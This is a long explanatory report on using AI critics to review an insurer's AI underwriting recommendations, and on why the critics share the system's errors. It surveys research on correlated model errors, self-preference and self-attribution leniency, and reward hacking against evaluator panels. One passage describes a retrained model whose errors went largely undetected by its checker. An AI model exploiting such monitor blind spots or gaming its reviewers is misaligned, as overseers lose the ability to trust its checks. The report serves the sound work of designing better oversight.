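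Suh and colleagues propose that the language model act as devil's advocate. It would point out where the prediction is uncertain, offer rival explanations, look for unfair differences between groups, and describe small changes to the application that would reverse the result. They didn't test these strategies, which they say still need empirical evaluation.

Two of the strategies need care even before testing. A language model can't know that 10% less debt would reverse a decision unless it can run the scoring system on the altered application. Otherwise, it may make up the answer. The other strategy asks users who disagree with the AI whether it might have noticed something they missed. This is a fair question when the AI is right, but otherwise it has the devil's advocate arguing for the wrong side.

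### What an objection should contain

Two models that have to agree on a review can settle on a bad one. Qiu and Gill tested their reviewer and critic on 100 real code changes and used F1, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how well the results matched human reviewers' comments. The score falls when a review misses human comments or adds others. The pair scored 0.457, and a single reviewer scored higher, at 0.495. In one case, the critic endorsed the reviewer's vague concerns and added another. In a second, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic conceded.

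Qiu and Gill then changed only the instructions. The critic now had to agree, disagree and cite specific code, or raise a concern that it couldn't back with code. The reviewer had to revise its comment accordingly if the critic cited code, or find code that settled the matter if the critic only raised a concern. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the five methods they compared. But they had designed the change by studying failures on the same benchmark, and a language model judged the matches, so the improvement may be smaller on new material.

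An underwriting critic could follow the same pattern. For each objection, it would name the disputed claim, quote the passage or guideline that contradicts it, and say how the recommendation would change. The category for concerns without proof matters just as much. The file for a riverside property may contain nothing that contradicts the recommendation to accept, so a good critic could at most note that the flood survey is missing, and a rule requiring a citation for every objection would exclude that concern.

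The critic's feedback also needs a length limit. Slack has its critic report only the three most important gaps in the evidence. In *Opera* (2026), a framework for programming agents, the critic can have only one note open at a time. Until the agent has dealt with that note, the critic must either update it or write nothing.

### Who revises, and how many rounds

In Roy and Singh's system, the model that made the recommendation also revises it, and the critic never sees the revised version. If revision introduced 10 or so new errors, only the underwriter could catch them. The paper's description of her screen lists evidence, reasoning and sources, but not the critic's objections. She may therefore see a tidier version of a bad recommendation without learning that the critic had objected. The insurer should show her the original recommendation, the objections and the revision together.

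Qiu and Gill have each revised version reviewed again. The reviewer and critic argue for at most five exchanges, and nobody may edit the code while they do. Slack sets no limit on rounds and lets the director agent decide when the investigation is finished.

Adding rounds doesn't necessarily make review stricter. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested models that could see an earlier round of fault-finding and repair while judging new work. These models raised fewer false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, but were not detectably better at telling good work from bad. A manual check found that the leniency helped in that setting. It would be less welcome at an insurer that worries mostly about missed errors, which is a reason to give any second round to a critic that hasn't seen the first.

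### When a case goes to a person

Every recommendation in Roy and Singh's system reaches an underwriter, and highly uncertain cases go to her at once. An insurer that wants people to read only some of the files needs a firmer rule. The critic in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) can accept a recommendation, send it back or escalate it. To be accepted, a recommendation needs a good overall score and must pass a set of explicit checks. When the critic escalates, the person receives the recommendation, the checks it failed, and a request for the minimum additional information needed to settle the matter. For a riverside house, that could be a request for a flood survey, which an underwriter can act on much faster than a general warning about location.

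The rule also has to cover a critic that breaks down. In *Opera*, if the critic times out or produces an unreadable reply, the programming agent continues without it. That's sensible when the critic's advice is optional. At the insurer, the same behavior would let an application through with no review, so a failed review should send the file to an underwriter.

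## Measuring whether system and reviewer make the same mistakes

Even a critic that never breaks down may make the same mistakes as the system. The insurer can check for this using old applications for which it now knows the right answers. It asks the critic for its own recommendation on each application before showing it the system's, then marks both sets of answers and checks whether the critic and the system got the same applications wrong.

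### Why overall agreement says little

Suppose the system and the critic each get 80 of 1,000 applications wrong, and each application has only one possible wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 6 applications, because 8% of 80 is 6.4. They will agree on about 853, nearly always because both are right. If both are instead wrong on 43 applications, they will agree on 926. The number of shared errors is then almost seven times as high, but agreement has risen only from 85% to 93%.

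Let p1 and p2 be the shares of cases that two judges get wrong. By chance alone, both would be wrong in p1·p2 of cases. The error correlation, written ρ, measures the departure from chance:

P(both wrong) = p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

When ρ is 0, the two judges are wrong on the same case only as often as expected by chance, and when ρ is 1, they are wrong on exactly the same cases. In the example, p1·p2 is 0.0064 and the square root is 0.0736, so with a correlation of 0.5 the probability that both are wrong is 0.0064 + 0.5 × 0.0736 = 0.0432, or about 43 applications in 1,000.

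Correlations are harder to read when the two error rates differ. If the system is wrong on 8% of cases and the critic on 20%, ρ can't exceed 0.59, even if the critic repeats every one of the system's errors. Reporting the number of shared errors next to the number expected by chance is safer. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), for example, two AI systems that check factual claims were both wrong on 66 claims, about three times the 21.6 expected by chance. Only one of them was wrong on another 75 claims, so each could have corrected some of the other's mistakes.

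The same adjustment applies to two reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compares AI systems that look for errors planted in astrophysics papers. Two systems that catch 80% and 91% of the numerical errors will both catch or both miss about 75% of them by chance. The correlations between systems, which adjust for this chance agreement, ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

### Leniency can look like a shared blind spot

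The reviewer in the insurer's first table made 124 mistakes: 32 misses and 92 false alarms. If these were distributed at random, about 10 would fall among the system's 80 errors, but 32 did. This excess does not by itself show a shared weakness, because it follows directly from the reviewer missing 40% of wrong recommendations while objecting to only 10% of sound ones. A reviewer that never objected would be wrong on exactly the same 80 applications as the system, with a correlation of 1, regardless of what it had learned.

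This is why the critic should make its own recommendation first. Another way to separate the two explanations is to check whether a reviewer is more lenient towards some models' errors than others'. *Verification Mirage* (2026) did this with questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from every model, including itself, with the source of each answer hidden. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each judge was and how readily the judges accepted each model's errors.

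### When there are several ways to be wrong

If the right answer is "refer", the insurer's system might accept while the critic declines. Both are wrong, but their disagreement at least alerts the insurer. *Agreement when both are wrong* is the share of cases that two judges both get wrong in which they give the same answer. With three possible answers, two judges who chose between the wrong ones at random would agree half the time. With two possible answers, there is only one wrong answer to give, so the measure is always 100% and isn't useful to the insurer.

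Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a single measure, called CAPA, that covers both problems. It compares the observed agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement assumes that an independent model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. A CAPA of zero means two models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often. In the insurer's two-answer example, CAPA is (0.926 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.5. It equals ρ here because the system and the critic have the same error rate.

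CAPA can also use the probability that a model gives to each answer. If one model gives "accept" 51% and another gives it 49%, their first choices differ, but CAPA treats them as similar because their probabilities are almost the same. If a supplier doesn't reveal the probabilities, the insurer can use the answers alone.

Tempting wrong answers make both measures harder to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They may share a misconception, or one option may be so attractive that almost any judge would choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by checking how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead adjusts for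 each model's tendency to favour certain options. In one of its comparisons, the remaining overlap was not statistically significant, but that comparison used only 12 questions. These adjustments help explain an overlap, but they matter less to the insurer, because a mistake that both models make gets through whatever its cause.

### The overlap across 350 models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured overlap in errors among more than 350 models using three datasets. Two came from leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. The Hugging Face leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm leaderboard supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450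 of the 1,800 pairs themselves for comparison.

On Helm, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

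When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. These figures account for the models' accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as their underlying design. A shared design added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. In the résumé data, the effect of a shared company was small and could have been due to chance.

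Agreement also rose with accuracy. On Helm, it rose by about 5.5 points when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, and it rose further when both models were accurate. The pattern was the same in the other two datasets. An insurer that replaces a mediocre critic with a better one may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may match the system's.

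Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. These model judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer earned credit whenever the judge had made the same mistake. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. The insurer would have the same problem if it estimated its system's accuracy from the critic's verdicts.

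The overlap can also hurt the people being evaluated. In a simulation, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so error may not explain the whole difference.

The résumé results are less certain than the multiple-choice results because the researchers used their own ratings as the right answers. If a researcher misjudged a résumé, every sensible model would appear wrong in the same direction. Kim and colleagues also point out that their measure treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong answers as equally bad.

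### Judges that favour models like themselves

Goel and colleagues tested whether a judge is more generous to a model that makes similar mistakes. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct solution.

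All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were lower but still between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

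The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The study shows only an association between similarity and lenient judging. Proving that similarity causes the leniency would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

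### Newer models

Kim's and Goel's results come from models that are well out of date. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three much stronger ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each model had to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. They were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 cases about safety, the correlation was 0.60 and average accuracy was only 71%. A majority vote of the three did slightly worse, at 68%.

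Whether the models came from the same supplier made little difference. In the 400 cases, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and much smaller, freely downloadable ones was only 0.07.

The formula shows that the small models are weaker reviewers than that last figure suggests. If a system is wrong 8% of the time, a leading model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56 would be wrong on about 60% of the system's errors. A small model that is wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would be wrong on about 45% of them. The small model would catch somewhat more errors, but it would also disagree with a third of the system's sound recommendations, compared with under 4% for the leading model. The insurer needs the catch rate and the false alarm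 rate as well as the correlation.

Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the correlation between strong models. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and all three models got those cases right, the test would count each case as a shared error. These false errors would make up more than a third of an 8% error rate. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference answers at random and found that the correlation barely changed, from 0.208 to 0.226. But this result is for small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few more have little effect on the correlation.

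Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

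### Several reviewers

Researchers often summarise a panel of judges by its *effective number of votes*, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

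The correct answer in Kohli's test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. On the three datasets, the equivalent figure for human judges was 4.0 to 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

The effective number describes how much statistical information a panel provides, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. An adversarial review may not use a majority vote anyway. If a single objection is enough to send a file to an underwriter, an error gets through only when every reviewer misses it. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

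Correlations between pairs can't show how often every reviewer will miss the same error. Imagine that three reviewers each miss 40 of the insurer's 80 errors, and that any two of them miss 20 in common, exactly as chance predicts. The correlation is zero for every pair. Yet both of these patterns fit:

| Which reviewers miss the error | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 60 |
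| Exactly two | 60 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 20 |

In pattern A, the three reviewers together catch everything. In pattern B, they miss 20 errors.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 5.2% of 330 maths problems. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models were only 2.1% to 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 5.2% is only 17 problems. An insurer with several reviewers should still count the errors that all of them missed, which requires no statistical modelling.

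### What a shared blind spot leaves behind

The insurer now considers several cheaper reviewers, each of which misses 52% of the 80 errors, or about 42. A file goes to an underwriter if any of them objects. If their misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss 27% of the errors (52% of 52%), or about 22, and five reviewers will all miss about 3.

Suppose instead that all the reviewers miss the same 40% of the errors, the 30 riverside houses and two others. Each reviewer also misses 20% of the other 48 errors, independently of the other reviewers. One reviewer alone still misses 52% of the errors, because 32 plus 20% of 48 is 41.6 out of 80, so testing a single reviewer's catch rate can't distinguish this case from the previous one. But two reviewers together now miss about 34 errors, and five miss about 32.

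To get the general formula, let s be the share of errors in the blind spot and m the chance that one reviewer misses any other error. Every error in the blind spot survives, which contributes s. The remaining share is 1 − s, and each of those errors survives k independent reviews with probability m × m × …, or m^k. Adding the two groups gives:

Residual share = s + (1 − s)m^k

More reviews shrink only the second part. The first part is a floor that no number of similar reviewers can lower.

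| Reviewers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 32.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 32.0 |

Adding reviewers also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of the 920 sound recommendations, two reviewers will wrongly flag about 175 files between them, and five will wrongly flag about 377. Going from two reviewers to five would therefore add about 200 false alarms and catch fewer than two more errors.

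### When errors vary in difficulty

Real errors have a range of miss rates, not just 100% and 20%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives each error its own probability, α, of being missed in a review. The share of errors that survives k reviews is then the average of α^k over all the errors. The formula above is the special case in which α is 1 for some errors and m for the rest.

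Each additional review catches a smaller share of the remaining errors because earlier reviews have already removed the easier ones. In the insurer's example, the blind spot contains 40% of the errors at the start, 77% of those left after one review, and 94% of those left after two.

Han models a case in which half the answers are initially wrong, each review catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same error is 0.3. After five reviews, 4.7% of the answers that pass are wrong, compared with the 0.2% expected if the reviews were independent. After ten reviews, the figures are 1.8% and 0.0006%.

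These figures assume that reviewers never reject a right answer. When Han drops that assumption, extra reviews can do harm. In one example, a review accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of right answers among those that pass every review rises from 50% to 79% after five reviews, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then, the reviews have rejected most of the right answers, and the remaining errors are almost impossible to detect. This problem applies to an insurer that issues only policies every reviewer has approved, but applies less where an underwriter examines each objection and can reinstate a sound recommendation.

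Han also assumes that all reviews of a given error have the same chance of missing it and are otherwise independent. This is reasonable for repeated runs of one critic, or for critics with the same weaknesses. It doesn't fit a panel of a language model, a flood engineer and a database check, where each reviewer would need its own α.

### Estimating the blind spot

The insurer can estimate s by running its critic at least twice on errors that the system is known to have made, with the critic's settings allowing its answer to vary between runs. Call the average share of errors missed in a single run M1, and the share missed in both runs M2. Rearranging the residual formula gives:

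m = (M1 − M2) / (1 − M1)

s = 1 − (1 − M1) / (1 − m)

If the critic misses 52% of the errors in a single run and 42.4% in both runs, then m is (0.52 − 0.424) / (1 − 0.52), or 20%. The value of s is then 1 − (1 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.2), or 40%.

This shortcut works only if the errors fall into two groups. Han's formulas for errors that vary smoothly in difficulty can produce the same M1 and M2. Two reviews would again leave 34 errors, but five would leave 26 and ten 21, with no floor. According to Han, two runs are enough to estimate the correlation between verdicts, but finding the floor takes many more. In simulations with 4,000 cases, five runs could hardly distinguish errors that the critic never caught from errors that it missed 97% of the time, but fifty could. Han tested the method only on simulated data.

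Fifty runs on 80 errors would take 4,000 reviews and cost about $1,000, at the 26 cents per case that Roy and Singh's critic added. The insurer may not need that much precision, since an error that the critic misses 97% of the time will almost always get through in normal use. Ten runs would give a useful list of errors that the critic never caught, which an underwriter could check for a common feature such as the river.

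The critic has to be tested on the system's own errors. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), one model checked other models' maths answers without seeing the correct solutions. It missed 12% of the smallest model's errors but 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, probably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. An insurer that upgrades its system should therefore retest its critic, even if the critic hasn't changed. These were single runs on maths problems, so the exact percentages may not carry over to insurance.

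The same experiments show why the insurer can't rely on the critic's verdicts to track errors. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained an answering model on corrections to the answers that the checker had rejected. Throughout the retraining, the checker judged about 3% of the answers delivered to users to be wrong. When those answers were compared with the correct solutions, between 14% and 32% were wrong.

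Even a separate answer key includes only the errors that its makers can recognise. If the underwriters who re-examine the old applications trained in the same dry years, they will mark the 30 riverside acceptances as correct and count 50 errors instead of 80. The critic from the first table, which caught 48 of those 50, will appear to have a catch rate of 96% and almost no blind spot. To find the other 30 errors, the insurer needs evidence from outside its files, such as flood maps or another insurer's claims from wetter years.

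## How review fails when the reviewer was trained like the system

Counting shared errors shows how often the system and the critic make the same mistakes, but not why. At the riverside houses, the cause was a gap in the files both models learned from. Critics can also miss errors for other reasons, even when they know enough to catch them. The right repair depends on the cause. Reviewing a draft in a new conversation may help a model that is too lenient with its own work, but it won't teach the model about floods.

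### Errors the model would catch in someone else's work

The cheapest way to get a critic is to give the system's own model different instructions, as Roy and Singh did. Such a model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as the user's, the model's own or the output of a tool such as a calculator. Several experiments suggest that the label affects whether the model objects to a mistake.

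Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same errors in two places. In one version, the wrong answer was in the user's message. In the other, it was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The roughly 2,000 problems ranged from trivial sums to maths with several steps. Tsui then compared how often each model still reached the right answer:

Blind spot = 1 − (share right after its "own" error) / (share right after the user's error)

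The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%. A model with a blind spot of that size that corrects 80% of the user's errors would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Nobody asked the models to check their replies, so the 64.5% is not the share of errors that survive a self-check. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Tsui attributes the gap to how models are trained. Developers train them on polished example answers. In the ordinary collections Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might mark a change of mind. Two collections written by *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, had medians of 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models showed little or no gap, and training a small model on 5,306 examples of that kind reduced its gap by 76%.

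In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Chen, Su and colleagues planted a wrong step in nine models' earlier reasoning, then instructed the models to check, as a reviewer would be instructed. In some versions, an exact copy of the step also appeared as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Llama 3.3 named and rejected the maths error in none of 30 cases without the copy and in 26 of 30 when the copy came from memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. The rise was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

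The new label doesn't account for all of the gain, because the copy also separated the erroneous step from the earlier reasoning. In a further test on one model, setting the claim apart without a new label produced part of the gain.

The copies made models more likely to report the error but did not make their final answers more accurate. Models that reported nothing often worked out the right answer anyway. Silent correction is still a problem for the insurer. If a model changes "accept" to "refer" without mentioning that the burglar alarm doesn't exist, the underwriter gets better advice, but the false fact may stay in the file and the insurer has no record that an error was caught.

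Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested something closer to a reviewer's job. Models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct, and software tests then showed which fixes worked. When a model rated fixes in a new conversation, it scored a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated a fix one turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. Most of the drop came from models rating failing fixes too highly.

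Models were more lenient when the code was in their own part of the conversation, but telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. In a related test on security risks, giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the leniency. That seems to conflict with Tsui's result for reasoning models, but Tsui's models were partway through an answer, while Khullar's were rating finished work. An insurer that buys a reasoning model can't assume that the leniency is gone.

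The critic's approval rate would depend on where the draft appears. To test for this, the insurer could collect wrong recommendations written by the critic's own model and have the critic review each one twice, once in the original conversation and once as an unsigned draft in a new one. Other models' mistakes won't work for this test. When Khullar and colleagues used another model's code, even the arrangements that had produced leniency scored 99%, so an insurer relying on a standard set of errors would have approved a critic that is lenient toward its own work.

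It is unclear how many real errors models would catch after a change of label. Tsui found that models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made naturally and left uncorrected when those errors were presented as someone else's. At the insurer, that would be three to nine of the 80 errors. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the others under any label. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a separate session, partly because of Tsui's result, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly.

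Review can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. In *SIRIS* (2026), 13 models decided whether recommendations still held when the simulator behind them was faulty, and then reviewed their own decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two correct answers.

### Preferring text like its own

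A model can also be biased towards its own answer when comparing it with another. According to Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that the better models were at recognising their own summaries of news articles, the more they preferred them. This may be because a language model gives higher scores to text it finds predictable, including its own, an explanation that Khullar and colleagues cite from other work that year.

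The early experiments didn't separate bias from accurate judgment, since a model that wrote the better summary should prefer its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measured bias as the score a judge model gives its own answers minus the score those answers deserve, as estimated by "gold" judgments from a panel of other models. This accounts for the quality of the judge's answers, provided that the panel doesn't share its biases.

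In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) noticed that a judge may also vote for its own bad answer out of uncertainty. A judge usually writes a bad answer because it finds the question hard, and it will probably find the answers hard to judge too, so it may choose between them almost at random.

To separate the two, Roytburg and colleagues took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. If the judge votes for the substitute as readily as it voted for its own answer, it is not showing self-preference.

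On one set of open-ended questions, a small Llama model gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of winning. It gave the substitute answers about 32%, so only 6.8 points could reflect self-preference. With the same comparison, a Qwen model's apparent 30% on a reading test became −6.5 points, meaning it slightly preferred the substitutes. Across the four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, about half the results lost statistical significance.

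The paper also gives a figure of 89.6%, but describes it in two incompatible ways. It is the share of measured self-preference that belongs to the results that stayed significant, according to the abstract, but the share explained by the judge's uncertainty, according to the introduction. The results for individual models are safer to rely on.

However, a Gemma model still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. Among six Qwen models of increasing size, the three smallest showed no self-preference on the open-ended questions, and the three largest showed 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. Six models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but an insurer shouldn't expect a stronger judge to be less biased.

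A critic that reads one recommendation at a time never has to choose between its own text and someone else's. A model's bias toward text like its own would matter if the insurer let it choose between the system's recommendation and one it wrote itself, or rank competing suppliers. The model might put first the supplier whose system it most resembles, while underwriters who read the same files without the suppliers' names prefer another. One check, based on Roytburg's method, is whether the judge accepts wrong recommendations just as easily from an unrelated system. If it does, the cause is poor judgment rather than bias.

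The leftover preference may come from the judge's misunderstandings rather than its style. The substitutes matched the judge's own answers only in being worse than the rival's, and they may have been less convincing. A judge that misunderstood a question when answering it will probably favour answers with the same misunderstanding when marking them. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make similar mistakes, which fits this explanation, but neither experiment isolates the cause. For the open-ended questions, the true ranking also came from models, so a preference shared by all the models, perhaps for a confident tone, would have counted as quality.

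### A wrong standard that both have learned

A critic can be strict, show no bias toward its own text, and still approve the riverside houses. Suppose the insurer's manual treats ten years without a claim as proof of low risk. The critic confirms that the house had ten such years and certifies the recommendation, applying the manual's standard correctly but missing that the standard is wrong.

A reviewer of a different design might avoid this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two *decision models*, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing an explanation, whereas the language models reason in words before answering. The judges scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, in 5,003 judgments for which human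 ratings existed.

In seven of the nine sets of material, most criteria had a graded scale. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these seven sets and compared them with three inexpensive language models' answers in the same 84 cases. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. The researchers estimated the 50.3% from how often each model gave that same wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and human rating, so a general habit of marking low doesn't explain the gap. More expensive models from the same three companies matched 94.8% of the errors. For the Decider's confident errors, the inexpensive models matched 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected.

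The scores for the English learners' essays illustrate a shared standard. Human raters placed 36.3% of their scores in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models each placed at most 4.2% there. An examiner who used one of these models to check another would have found them in agreement that very few essays deserved a high score.

The models may not have been wrong, though. Where several people had rated each text, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, that the judges may read criteria too literally or hesitate to give top marks, and that similar training may have given the judges similar expectations. They write of these explanations that "our data cannot tell them apart".

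The training explanation is plausible but hard to check. The Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of its examples, and one of the three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, is from the same family as Sol. Neither TypeSafe nor the makers of the language models disclose their training data. The Decider's essay results also complicate the explanation based on missing conventions. In its best setting, it gave exactly the human rating 51.0% of the time, about as often as a human rater matched the others (51.4%), while the three language models did so between 14% and 30% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain why.

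The insurer would need to know the cause before spending money on a repair. If its experienced underwriters follow a rule about rivers that isn't in the manual, adding it may be enough. If the models learned the wrong expectation in training, they may still give the added rule too little weight. Rao and Callison-Burch propose, but haven't run, a test in which people with no training in the scale get the same written criteria. If those people make the models' mistakes, the criteria are probably incomplete.

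A shared wrong standard is fairly easy to detect when there are human judgments for comparison. In all seven graded sets, the judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with the people. In six of the seven, Jev and every language model also marked lower than the people did, whereas scattered mistakes would have gone in both directions. An insurer, for example, might notice that its system and critic both underestimate losses in one district, but only after the claims arrive.

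A shared standard also undermines a popular way to save money. Jev costs a small fraction of what a language model costs, so an insurer might let Jev settle the cases in which it is confident and send only the doubtful ones to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such arrangements using their recorded verdicts. With the inexpensive language models as backup, the best result beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even when they chose the cut-off with hindsight. The language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident. The insurer would therefore get a second opinion on doubtful roofs but approve the riverside houses without one, and a language model would probably have approved those houses too.

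### Choosing by the reviewer's score

So far, the critic has judged whatever the system produced. The insurer might instead have the system write 32 drafts for each application and submit the one that a panel of critics scores highest. The panel's mistakes then affect which draft the underwriter sees.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this case mathematically. In the simplest version of their model, each critic's score has three parts:

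Score = true quality + shared error + individual error

The shared error is the same for every critic but differs from draft to draft. The individual errors are independent. If J critics each score a draft and the insurer takes the average, the variance of the average's error (the usual measure of how widely it spreads) is:

Variance of the average's error = variance of shared error + (variance of individual error) / J

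Adding critics shrinks only the second term. What remains is similar to the floor in the residual-error formula, except that the critics here give scores instead of flags.

Disagreement between the critics doesn't reveal the error they share either, because it depends only on their individual errors. If every critic gives a draft 8 out of 10, the draft may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and the critics may share an error of 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so the insurer needs evidence from outside the panel.

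Choosing the highest-scoring draft makes the critics' shared error matter more, because the winner among many drafts is likely to be both good and overrated. Under assumptions that rule out frequent extreme errors, Afrin and Shihab show that the winner's score is overstated on average by at most √(2v × ln K), apart from any constant error that affects all drafts equally. Here v describes the spread of the error in the critics' average score, and K is the number of drafts. Going from 2 drafts to 32 raises this limit by a factor of about 2.2.

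Their simulated model allows an exact illustration. Suppose that the quality of drafts has a standard deviation of 1, that each critic's error does too, and that any two critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the insurer picks the best-scoring of 32 drafts, the results are as follows, in standard deviations:

| Critics on the panel | True quality above the average draft | Overstatement by the panel |
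|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.67 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 0.85 |

Selection improves the drafts in this example, but the panel always overestimates the improvement. Going from 4 critics to an unlimited number removes only about a sixth of the overestimate.

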